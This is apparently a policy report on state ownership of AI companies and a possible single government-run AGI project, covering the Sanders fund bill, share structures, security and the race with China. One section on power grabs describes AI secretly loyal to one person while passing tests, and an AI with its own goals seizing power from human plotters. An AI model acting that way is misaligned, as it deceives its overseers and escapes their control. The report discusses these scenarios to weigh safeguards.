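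The special share in the last column is a golden share, like those China's government has in some internet companies. Britain kept golden shares in several companies it privatised in the 1980s. The United States got one in 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel. The American share lets the president stop the company from moving its headquarters or sending jobs abroad, but it brings no income. Within months, US Steel dropped a plan to halt work at an Illinois plant, reportedly after the commerce secretary threatened to use the share.

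Avi-Yonah wants the US government to have golden shares in the leading AI companies, because he thinks control matters more than revenue. The terms could let officials block the release of model weights or a training run above a certain size. But a golden share covers only the decisions listed in its terms, and the government can't use it to make a company do anything new.

An ordinary stake can give a government much less control. In August 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but it got no board seat and agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters.

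### How much say would Anthropic's shares give?

Many technology companies also give some shares more votes than others. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Anthropic plans to have five classes, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed in October to go public.

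| Class | Main holders | Votes | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Public investors and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| **E** | Employees other than the founders | Only on a few matters | No |
| **F** | The seven founders, who share a single share | 50.1% of the total | No |
| **N** | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
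| **T** | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the board | No |

If the government bought a tenth of the Class A shares, it would have just under 5% of the votes. Even if it bought all of them, the founders could outvote it with their one share. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares their votes usually won't change the result.

If most of the founders can't agree how to vote, however, their votes are split in the same proportion as those of Class A holders. The founders' voting share disappears if the group that holds it has fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust would still choose most of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left. He thinks the founders and employees together can overrule it until then.

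A government that wanted a say in Anthropic's decisions would need a special share like those held by the founders or the trust. If it wanted only money, Class N shares would be enough.

### The Sanders bill

The most detailed ownership proposal of 2026 is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a US Senate bill that Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June. It would create a state-owned investment fund and fill it with shares in AI companies.

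Each company would pay a one-time tax in new shares, enough to give the fund half of the company. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to the fund for free. Whenever it later issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to give the fund the same number.

The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centres, computing hardware for AI, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. It would cover far more than AI laboratories. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) names Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft among the companies affected. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split off their AI work, which would be very hard for a company that uses AI in nearly everything it sells.

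A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate the members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House, with no more than four from one party. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. The commission would put as many directors on each company's board as the fund's shares allowed. These directors could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit, and other shareholders couldn't sue them for it.

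Sanders presents this as a way for the public to block harmful decisions. Because some classes of shares carry more votes than others, his bill would give the fund half of every class, regardless of a company's own rules. Read literally, the bill would require Anthropic to issue a second founders' share and a second trust share. The fund would then have exactly half the votes, so it could block a proposal but couldn't pass one if everyone else opposed it. The trust and the fund could also deadlock over who sits on the board.

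The bill also bars the commission from using its votes to coordinate how competing companies behave. This clause is meant to prevent a cartel, but it might also stop the commission from making every developer pause at once, even though Sanders says the public must be able to slow AI down. The commission could still tell one company to pause, but that company would lose more business than if its rivals paused too.

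#### Where would the money come from?

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from Sanders's office, estimates that the fund would start out worth $7 trillion. A 5% annual payout would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per American.

The bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Private shareholders would own the other half of each company and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total, more than the four biggest American cloud companies planned to invest in 2026. Sanders conceded to reporters that many AI companies aren't yet profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The bill doesn't guarantee the payments, since Congress would have to approve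 them.

The bill has very little chance of passing for now. Roll Call judged it unlikely to get through a Republican Congress, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) still listed it in committee in mid-August. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and Sanders or another member would have to reintroduce it.

### Trump's partnership and OpenAI's 5%

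President Trump has talked about a much looser arrangement. On 5 June he told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner of the AI companies. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that officials had already held early talks with AI executives about companies handing over shares voluntarily. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first suggested the idea to Trump in early 2025.

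In early July, the Financial Times reported that Altman had suggested the leading AI companies each give 5% of their shares to a US sovereign fund (cited in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). OpenAI hoped the proposal would ease political pressure over the risks of its models and over who profits from them, according to *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington* (Wang, 2026).

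These reports described talks, not a deal. A few days later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic hadn't discussed a stake with the White House. None of the share classes in Anthropic's October filing is for the government. Creating a national fund to hold such shares would also require a law. Trump called for a fund in February 2025, but an executive order can't create it, as Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute notes in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*.

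Even if the 5% plan covered every company in the Sanders bill, the fund would be worth only about $700 billion, and paying out 5% of it would give each person about $100. The plan would also give the government hardly any power to stop a company from doing something dangerous, which is why Sanders wants to go further than Altman.

### Sharing the gains

Supporters of public ownership often begin their case with training data. AI companies trained their models on books, code, pictures and conversations that hundreds of millions of people produced, mostly without paying them. An essay from the LPE Project, which publishes work on law and political economy, argues that the models would be worthless without this data, so the public deserves part of the profits.

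This seems a fair argument for paying people something, but it doesn't explain why the right share is half, or why only Americans should get it. DeHaven objects that the Norwegian and Alaskan funds Sanders cites as models got their money from resources those governments already owned or controlled.

A better argument for government ownership starts from what AGI might do to wages. If AI replaces much human work, governments will collect less tax on wages just as more people need help, but shares in AI companies would probably gain value. Avi-Yonah traces the Sanders bill to two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, who make this argument. They add that a requirement to hand over shares is harder to avoid than a tax on profits, because a company can't escape it by reporting no profit to the tax office while telling investors it is doing well.

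But a government can share in the gains from AI without owning any part of the companies. The economist Dean Baker points out that the 21% US corporate tax already works rather like a 21% stake. Osmonbekov (2026) describes a House proposal to tax large AI companies in cash, at a rate that would rise automatically with unemployment, and spend the money on creating jobs. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders prefer energy taxes and publicly built AI (Schneier and Sanders, 2026, *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*).

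Shares have an advantage over taxes on profits or sales because they can make the public richer while a company is still losing money, as long as investors expect it to do well later. But they are also riskier for the government, because its holding could lose most of its value if those investors are wrong.

### Giving the public a voice

A public representative on the board could learn about a dangerous model while the company was still using it only internally. This would help when outside evaluators see only what companies choose to show them. The representative could also object before the company committed to a decision, whereas regulators often find out afterwards.

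The public might not learn much, though. Directors normally have to keep company secrets, and the Sanders bill doesn't require the commission to publish confidential information that could affect share prices. A law could instead give government inspectors the same access as a director, without making them responsible for the company's finances.

### Can an owner regulate its own company?

The US government already buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and sometimes sues them. DeHaven's main objection to government ownership is that owning part of these companies would make it harder for the government to do these things neutrally.

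Suppose a regulator is considering blocking a model, which would reduce the company's value by $10 billion. A government with a 5% stake would lose $500 million, and one with a 50% stake would lose $5 billion. If the fund sent everyone a yearly payment, voters might notice the loss too. A tax on profits creates the same conflict of interest, but usually a smaller one, because the government doesn't also lose money whenever the share price falls.

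The government might also protect the companies it partly owns from competitors. It could enforce antitrust law less strictly against them, buy their products even when others were better, or restrict foreign models that undercut them. OpenAI's proposal raises this worry in particular, because a company might think favourable treatment was worth giving up 5% of its shares. The Sanders bill reduces favouritism among large American companies by taking half of each one, but start-ups and foreign developers would still be competing with companies the government half owned. The bill bans using the fund to bail out a failing AI company, though a later Congress could pay for a bailout with other money.

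Avi-Yonah thinks the conflict is somewhat less serious when a stake requires an act of Congress than when a president negotiates it privately. But he warns that voters may blame the government when AI it partly owns does serious harm. That might make officials more careful, or give them a reason to play down the harm.

When a government owns companies it also regulates, the usual safeguard is to have independent managers run the investments. Norway's oil fund goes further by investing only abroad, which mostly keeps it from owning companies that Norwegian officials regulate. An American AI fund couldn't do that, because its purpose would be to own American companies. The commission Sanders proposes would have fixed terms and would have to publish its votes. However, since 2020 the Supreme Court has made it easier for presidents to dismiss the heads of independent agencies, so fixed terms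 might not protect the commissioners. Making them more independent would also give voters less say over them, which would weaken one of the main arguments for public ownership.

Non-voting shares would prevent the government from running the companies, but it would still have a financial conflict of interest. A golden share would instead give the government a veto but no income to protect. That doesn't seem better than a law, though, because a law could apply the same rule to every developer and let courts check how officials used it.

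### Political control of the models

David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, worries more about what a government could do with the models than about money. He warned in June that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. A government could use AI to spy on Americans, rewrite history, and make public benefits depend on approved behaviour. Sacks expects conservatives to be the targets, but a government of any party could use the same powers against its opponents.

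How likely this is depends on the kind of stake. A government with non-voting shares couldn't order a company to change its model's answers. If the government controlled half the board, it could pressure the company privately, and users might never find out why the answers had changed. The commission must publish its shareholder votes, but that wouldn't reveal a director's private request to the managers.

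The government can pressure a company it doesn't own, but Anthropic was free to refuse the Pentagon's terms and go to court. If half its directors had answered to the government, it would have been much less likely to do either.

### Would investors still pay for AGI?

Critics told The Center Square that the Sanders bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive work abroad. The effect on new investment could be large. If a company raised $10 billion by selling new shares, the fund would get as many free shares as the investors bought, so it would still own half the company, including half of the new money. For the new investors to get shares worth $10 billion, the existing private shareholders would have to lose $5 billion. They would gain only if the company could turn the $10 billion into more than $20 billion in value.

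A company could avoid some of this by borrowing or by using its profits. The bill is also meant to stop companies from escaping by moving their headquarters abroad, but it can't stop people from founding the next AI company in another country. A 5% stake would do far less damage, and so would a one-time tax if investors believed the government wouldn't take more later.

Someone who thinks companies are rushing towards AGI might welcome slower investment. But a levy on shares is a crude way to slow them down, because it would also make safety research and protection against theft harder to pay for.

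*Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that taking half a company's shares without payment violates the Fifth Amendment. The bill calls the levy an excise tax, and courts rarely treat a tax as a taking of property. But in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the government couldn't make raisin growers hand over part of their crop without compensation, and courts might treat a levy of shares the same way. If the companies won, the government would owe them about $7 trillion, roughly what it spends in a year.

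### Full nationalization

Some writers think even half ownership by the government isn't enough. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that society can't leave to a few very rich men. He points out that people who build AI say it could kill everyone, and that the public can't see inside the companies to judge whether this is true or just a way to attract investors.

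Ackerman also attacks the bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. He says it would let regulators block a model only if the model risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. He treats this as permission to hurt up to 50 people, which is unfair because a company could still face lawsuits or prosecution for smaller harms. But he has a point that a company shouldn't decide how much danger the public has to accept.

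His complaint about secrecy is at least as good a reason for inspections as for ownership. A state that regarded AI as a weapon would probably keep its work more secret than companies do. Full ownership would let the government give up profits to be careful, without having to persuade private shareholders, but it wouldn't remove the pressure to beat other countries.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Schneier and Nathan Sanders suggest waiting to nationalize the companies until their price falls. They argue that the government could then direct the models towards democratic values instead of profit. The government would owe shareholders less after a crash, but it might take on the companies' debts and contracts. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. He also reports that it had $131 billion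 on hand in October, so investors hadn't rejected it yet.

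## Should one state-run project replace competing companies?

A single state-run project would combine the leading AI companies' researchers, chips and models under one management. This goes further than state ownership, since a government could own all the companies and still let them compete. A single project would end the race between American companies and give the security agencies one project to protect. But it could speed up the race with China, and it would put AGI under whoever controlled the government, with very few people left who could refuse an order. Mainly because of that last danger, a single project is probably worse than several well-regulated companies, though nobody can be very confident about this.

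### Two proposals and what came of them

Leopold Aschenbrenner described the best-known version of a single state-run project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the US government to neglect AGI for years and then act suddenly, as it did in March 2020, when Congress approved trillions of dollars within weeks of COVID-19 spreading widely. The trigger might be an AI hacking critical systems by itself or the discovery of Chinese spies in American laboratories. The leading companies would then merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for a trillion-dollar computing cluster. He expected this to be under way between late 2026 and 2028.

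A state-run project needn't involve nationalization. Aschenbrenner imagines a joint venture between the laboratories, the cloud companies and the government, perhaps under defence contracts like Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. After the most dangerous period, the companies could sell civilian products, much as Boeing used technology from its air force bombers in the 707 airliner. He admits that private firms would be unusually close to the finished weapon, whereas no contractor may hold an assembled nuclear bomb. The joint venture could still pass the IAPS researchers' test for a state-led project.

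Aschenbrenner presents the Project mainly as a prediction, although he also calls it the only sane option. By December 2026, some of what he predicted had happened. AI agents had broken into real companies, and the government had intervened in the industry several times but hadn't merged any laboratories. His forecast runs to 2028, so it is too early to call it wrong.

The USCC, the commission that advises Congress on China, made its recommendation in November 2024. All 12 commissioners voted for the *2024 Report to Congress*, which put a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI first among its ten key recommendations. They asked Congress for two specific measures:

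- Multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress usually approves money a year at a time, so a longer commitment would make it safer for a company to build something that takes several years.
- A "DX rating" for the things AI developers need. This is the highest priority the US government can give an order under the Defense Production Act. A chipmaker with a DX order has to fill it before other customers' orders, including military orders with a lower rating.

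Neither measure would merge any companies. Despite its name, the recommendation was closer to very generous sponsorship than to Aschenbrenner's Project, and it would have been state-led only if the contracts let officials control development and take the model. Anyone drafting those contracts would also have had to choose between the commissioners' two definitions of AGI, which were AI that is at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and AI that would beat the sharpest human minds at every task.

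In February 2025 two commissioners were still promoting the idea in an interview with Axios (2025). That month Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026). But Congress hasn't created the programme.

In 2026, the White House took an approach that is nearly the opposite of one state-run project. Its Super Intelligence Force is meant to carry out the September accord with six separate AI developers, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let the industry form its own body to set safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). At its first meeting, in October, the Force commissioned a report on AI risks and asked the Pentagon official Emil Michael to set up incident reporting (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs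 gain ground*).

### How much does AGI resemble the bomb or the moon landing?

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | One AGI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | A working atomic bomb | People on the moon and safely back | No agreed test of success |
| **Secrecy** | Secret from most of Congress | Mostly public | Secret weights and methods, at least |
| **Use** | One weapon | One journey, with useful by-products | Nearly all cognitive work |
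| **Who had the talent** | Universities and industrial firms | Government research centres and aircraft companies | A few AI companies |
| **Private money beforehand** | Almost none | Very little | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year |

A state-run AGI project would lack the clear target that the atomic bomb and Apollo projects had. In 1941 British scientists calculated that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, and a test in New Mexico four years later showed that a bomb was possible. Apollo had an even simpler test of success, which was to land astronauts on the Moon and return them safely. There is no similar calculation for AGI, and officials could spend months arguing about whether they had already built it.

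A single state-run AGI project could keep several teams working on different approaches, as the Manhattan Project did when it separated uranium in several ways while also building reactors to make plutonium. That would preserve some of the variety that competition produces, although the same managers would decide which team was right.

The biggest difference from the Manhattan Project is where the talent and money were at the start. Before the Army took over, the physicist Enrico Fermi had waited months to receive only $6,000 for his research. Government money changed what he and his colleagues could do. Today's AI researchers already have good pay and enormous numbers of chips. Aschenbrenner would subject them to extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Some would resign, and others would fail the vetting because they are foreign. Competition also lets the best-run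 company overtake the others, whereas a single project is stuck with the managers the government picks.

Government money would also make less difference than it did in the 1940s, because the big cloud companies already invest far more each year than the Manhattan Project or Apollo cost in its peak year.

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that any national AGI effort should copy the Apollo programme. Chessen is a RAND fellow, and Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. Their programme would be public and civilian, and would fund research, adoption, education and technical approaches that companies neglect. They warn that a secret military project could make people distrust AI, as the association with weapons made them distrust nuclear power. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because nuclear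 plants also ran far over budget.

They also give Apollo too much credit, since it had a single goal. After the first landings its funding shrank, and NASA cancelled the last three missions. A programme to spread AI through the whole economy for decades wouldn't look much like Apollo or the Manhattan Project. Openness also has limits, because a project can't publish model weights it is trying to protect from theft.

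### Would one project be harder to steal from?

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone almost justifies the Project. He believes that no private company could hold out against Chinese intelligence if stealing the weights became its top priority, and that only the government could supply the vetting, counterintelligence and physical protection for data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, claims that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory. Outsiders can't check this, but the general worry is reasonable. Hashim and Irwin report that in October 2026 OpenAI discovered an alleged spy, whom the FBI then arrested.

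In that case, a company and the government also worked together without merging. Governments lose secrets too. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, and in 2017 criminals and foreign governments used hacking tools stolen from the NSA in attacks that shut down hospitals and ports.

Whether merging the companies would make theft of model weights less likely depends on how much harder thieves would try to steal from the merged project. Suppose three companies have models of similar quality, and each has a 10% chance of losing its weights this year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A merged project that kept the risk at 10% would be much safer. But if its greater value to thieves raised the risk to 30%, theft would be slightly more likely than before the merger.

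One project has fewer security systems to defend than three, but it also has a bigger staff than any of them. If three laboratories with 100 people each became a crash programme with 1,000, a spy would have more than three times as many people to try to recruit. Forethought expects one project to be better at keeping out terrorists and small states than at keeping out China, which has the skill and the motive to respond with a bigger effort.

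The government could also secure several companies separately, by helping them directly or by legally requiring good security. Researchers at Forethought see no reason in principle why this couldn't work, though they say they aren't security experts. The main drawback is that the best security staff are scarce, and three projects would need three teams of them. But three projects are harder to sabotage. A rival that destroyed the only American project would stop the whole American effort, at least for a time.

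### Would the race end or move abroad?

A merger would remove the commercial reason for American companies to rush. Teams inside the project might still compete for chips and promotion, but none would go bankrupt for coming second. But the project should be compared with well-regulated companies, not unregulated ones. A law that made every developer wait 60 days before using a new model for research, as Amodei has proposed, would remove much of the pressure to rush without a merger.

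The effect on China is harder to predict. By pooling its chips, the United States might get far enough ahead that it could slow down later. Berg and Ho thought a national project could have four to five times the computing power of the largest company project. If better software has the same effect as doubling computing power every six months, that advantage is worth 12 to 14 months of software progress. But a merger that stopped research for a year while lawyers and managers reorganised the companies would use up nearly all of the gain.

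China might also respond by starting an AGI project, which it doesn't seem to have today. Chessen and Martell point out that China is very good at the construction such a race would require. It planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035, and its power generation has been growing five times as fast as America's. Forethought mentions the worse possibility that China blockades Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips.

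China might have too few advanced chips to keep up. The merger would then lengthen the United States' lead and give it less reason to hurry. Forethought lists this among the ways its scepticism could be wrong. Its best guess is still that China would speed up and try harder to steal the weights, which would intensify the race between the two countries.

### Would leaders spend their lead on safety?

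A lead makes AI safer only if the people in charge use it to slow down. The AI Futures Project sorts the possible routes to AGI into four plans, which Marsh defines in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the group's blog.

| Plan | Who sets the pace | How it makes time for safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | The United States and China, under a verified agreement | Both countries slow down |
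| **B** | The US government, without a strong international agreement | It builds a lead of at least a year, then spends it |
| **C** | One or more companies that are somewhat worried about safety | They gather chips to get ahead, then spend the lead |
| **D** | Competing companies, with a leader that isn't worried | A few employees do what they can |

The safety argument for a national project is based on Plan B, in which the government would build the most capable AI that people can still control, then use it for a year or more of research on making later systems safe. Plan B wouldn't strictly require merging the companies, because the government could coordinate willing ones. But the government would also have to sabotage projects that refused to cooperate, including Chinese ones.

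A single authority could pause development more easily than competing companies can. Anthropic lost time against its competitors when it delayed for six weeks in 2026, and it couldn't make OpenAI wait. The head of a national project could stop all American frontier training with one decision, without losing customers. Aschenbrenner compares the period after AGI to fighting a war, with difficult decisions every week and very poor information. He doubts that regulators could keep up.

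But Aschenbrenner also describes a scenario that shows why a pause might not happen. Officials are considering a three-month delay because their safety tests look ambiguous, then hear that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. A government that had persuaded Congress to spend trillions of dollars on beating China would find it very hard to wait. Forethought also argues that a project founded to win a race may be reluctant to stop even when its lead gives it time to. Aschenbrenner isn't confident that the government would be competent, but he thinks the companies would be worse.

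A single state-run project would also leave fewer people to point out mistakes. Today, evaluators such as METR can publish criticism of a company, even if the company removes some of the evidence. A classified project could stop publication altogether. If its scientists chose the wrong approach to safety, no independent American laboratory would be trying another one.

Even a project that used its lead well would need a way to end the race, and Marsh sees only bad options. The United States could use superior AI to impose its will on everyone else, or hand control to AI that might not share human goals. China could see either coming and risk a world war to prevent it. Or the two countries could make a deal late, after years of hostility and chip production had made cheating much harder to detect.

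This is why the AI Futures Project prefers Plan A, which gets its extra time from an agreement instead of a lead. In its scenario *AI 2040*, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the idea is to spread the change over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, thinks the economy could still double every year during the slowdown, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

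Plan A depends on each country being able to check on the other. Marsh suggests that the United States start with a register of advanced chips, and with equipment that would let a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. In 2025 he thought Plan A was the least likely of the four plans, and the AI Futures Project calls *AI 2040* a recommendation, not a prediction. A government can prepare for both Plan A and Plan B, even if Plan B looks like the realistic choice because a deal seems out of reach. A chip register would be useful in either case.

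### Who could refuse an order?

Anyone trying to seize power has always needed help from many people, including soldiers, drivers, technicians and clerks, and any of them can stall, resign or call a journalist. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some officers held back from clearing the building, legislators got inside and voted to end martial law, and it was lifted about six hours after it began.

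AI could do most of the jobs that an illegal plan would otherwise need people to do. Suppose a plan needs the help of 200 people, and each has a 2% chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that none of them does is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%. If AI does all but ten of the jobs, the chance rises to 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. This calculation assumes that people act independently, but real people take courage from one another, and a careful plotter picks loyal helpers. Replacing people with obedient machines would still remove many of the opportunities for someone to object.

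This could happen inside an AGI project well before it happened in an army. Once AI did most of the research, the head of the project might need only a few engineers, or perhaps none, to change how the models behave. Whoever controlled those models could later supply them to the armed forces, the police and the tax office.

Forethought's researchers have studied how a small group might use AI to take over a country, and they emphasise three dangers.

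- **Open loyalty to one leader.** An organisation could replace staff who serve the law with AI that does whatever the person at the top wants.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone could train an AI to behave normally in every test while it quietly served one person. If that AI helped to build later models, it could pass the loyalty on.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack and persuade far better than anyone trying to stop them.

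One project would make all three worse. Rival companies have the skill to find a hidden loyalty in a competitor's model and good reason to expose it, but a merged project would have no American rivals. It also wouldn't have to sell its best models to stay in business, so it could more easily limit them to a small group. Everyone else would then have weaker AI to check what the project was doing. Marsh adds that leaders in a race can always say that secrecy is necessary and that openness would only slow the country down.

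A single project would also be closer to the president. Forethought points out that the president has limited attention, and one project could get much more of it than each of several companies would. The project would gain access to the government's other powers, such as its police and spies, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other.

Losing control of AI and losing control of the government could also happen together. Plotters who used AI in a coup would have trouble finding people to oversee it, because those people might stop the coup. An AI with goals of its own would then have an unusually good opportunity to take power from the plotters.

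#### Could a company seize power instead?

Aschenbrenner thinks companies are the greater danger. If AI becomes as powerful as he expects, the chief executive of a leading lab might be able to overthrow the US government. He compares giving an executive that power to letting Elon Musk command the nuclear arsenal. Elected governments already control militaries that could kill nearly everyone in their countries, and courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders have long kept those militaries in check.

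By contrast, he says, the governance structures that AI labs invented for themselves collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He is apparently referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman and had to reinstate him within five days.

This argument is serious but has a gap. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner says that a chief executive wouldn't need his employees' cooperation because AI would already have replaced most of them. The same would be true of a president with an automated project. Generals who refuse illegal orders are a good safeguard only while the orders have to go through them. Employees still mattered in the OpenAI example from 2023. Altman came back largely because nearly all of them threatened to leave, and AI staff wouldn't do that unless someone had trained them to.

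A company would also start from a weaker position. It has no army or prisons, nobody has a duty to obey it, and both the government and its competitors would try to stop it. The head of a national project could have both AGI and the state's existing powers. However, a company might find it easier to prepare in secret, and its competitors would offer little protection if its AI had improved itself far beyond theirs.

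Having several companies is therefore a safeguard only if several stay close to the front. The rising cost of training might reduce their number, but not necessarily to one. Forethought reasons that there is room for a second company if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to develop. If each company spent $200 billion on development and total revenue were $500 billion, two companies could split the revenue equally and each make a profit.

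The government could also stop a leader from pulling too far ahead. Forethought suggests outside oversight of how the company trains and uses its AI, and cheap public access to models nearly as good as its best. It also suggests making the leader sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with less than a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. If effective computing power grew tenfold each year, rivals could buy models that were about a year old. This would strongly limit one company's power, but valuable weights would be stored in more places, making them easier to steal.

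#### What could restrain a single project?

Supporters of a national project can reply that good rules would prevent most of this, but the American nuclear chain of command is a poor model for such rules, because the president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. Gibbons notes that, according to polls, most Americans are uncomfortable with this power, that some members of Congress have tried to limit it, and that several other nuclear powers require more than one person to decide. She sees a similar problem in AI companies, where one executive can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Moving that decision to the White House wouldn't solve the problem if one person still made it.

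The main proposals for avoiding this each have a weakness.

| Danger | Safeguard | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **AI obeys an illegal order** | Train every model to refuse to help with a coup, and require several people to approve any change to this | A leader may demand a special version that doesn't refuse |
| **AI has a secret loyalty** | Let independent experts inspect the training data, the training process and the finished model | A hidden loyalty could be very hard to find |
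| **A few people have exclusive access** | Give Congress, the courts and outside companies models close to the best | More people could steal or misuse them |
| **The project serves the ruling party** | Require the Senate to confirm its leaders, and ban the project from lobbying, buying advertisements or investing in the media | A friendly Senate may not object, and the project could break the rules |

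Some of these safeguards are worth having whether or not one project replaces the companies. A president could also pressure three separate laboratories to train obedient models, so the rule against helping with coups should apply to every laboratory's models. Records of how the most powerful people use AI would also be useful, provided those people can't delete them.

Aschenbrenner himself proposed the Senate confirmations because he didn't want to repeat the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, whose purpose Harry Truman learned only after becoming president. Marsh would also give a small joint committee of Congress its own AI experts and the power to demand confidential information. A committee with members from both parties would be harder to capture than one official, although Congress could abolish it.

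Forethought isn't convinced by any plan it has seen. A company that has competitors must keep selling its products or lose customers, but a single project shares its models only because a policy requires it to. Forethought's researchers ask supporters what would make the project obey its limits once it was more powerful than anyone who could enforce them. The most plausible answer is to put safeguards in place early, while the project still depends on thousands of people and on money from Congress. This answer is incomplete, because a later leader could remove the safeguards one at a time.

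### Between one project and many

Forethought's researchers guess that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but they are much surer that nobody should be confident either way. People disagree partly because they differ on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought's researchers put this risk at less than 10%. Suppose a merger would cut it by a quarter but add five percentage points to the risk of dictatorship. If the risk of losing control is 8%, the merger reduces it by two points, which is less than it adds to the risk of dictatorship. If the risk of losing control is 60%, the merger reduces it by 15 points and looks much better.

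However, merging the companies makes sense only to someone who thinks the danger is high and also trusts the project's leaders to slow down. Barnett and Scher are far more worried about losing control than Forethought is, but they still advise against a national project because they doubt that racing to build one would make AI easier to control.

Some arrangements fall between one project and many. Forethought describes a public project that would do only pretraining and safety testing, then share models close to the best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. The government would control the most dangerous step without controlling everything built on it. Alternatively, the companies could stay separate but need a central body's permission to train a much more capable model. That would slow the domestic race and still let several groups catch one another's mistakes.

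A government can merge the companies later, but a merger would be hard to undo because the project's leaders would have to give up power. Aschenbrenner argues against waiting, saying that a late merger would be chaotic and that thieves would already have the weights. These risks are a good reason to spend the next few years on security, vetting and emergency plans, which the government can work on while the companies remain separate.

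## Which part of a government should manage the push?

If the US government led an AGI project, the Energy Department would probably be the best agency to run it, because it has long managed secret research by contractors. A different agency should judge whether the AI is safe, and it would need legal power to stop the project. The government's existing AI testers have much of the skill for that job, but they lack that power and have been losing their independence from the White House.

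### What forecasters expected in 2025

Six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy met online for three hours for the IAPS workshop described in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. They tried to predict whether the government would lead and which part of it would be in charge. Between them, the experts had worked in the Defense Department, the CIA, an Energy Department laboratory and two AI companies, among other places.

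For the main question, participants assumed that someone in the United States would develop an AI that makes research on AI algorithms and designs ten times faster by the end of 2035. A team using it could do in one week what would take ten weeks without modern AI. Participants then estimated the chance that a government-led project would build and acquire the first such AI.

Each participant first made a forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. They then read each other's forecasts under pseudonyms, looked at historical data, discussed their disagreements and made a final forecast. The organisers averaged these final forecasts without asking anyone to agree.

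The average estimate was 34%. Policy experts averaged 40% and forecasters 28%. Participants also gave a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer of an ideal, fully informed forecaster. The average range was 11% to 61%, so the 34% is very rough. The 34% can be broken down by the form the project might take.

| Form | Chance | A reason for | A reason against |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Consortium of laboratories** | 14% | The government wouldn't have to pick a winner | Rival companies may work together badly |
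| **Single private contractor** | 9% | Companies already want to build this AI and would welcome the money | The government would have to pick a winner |
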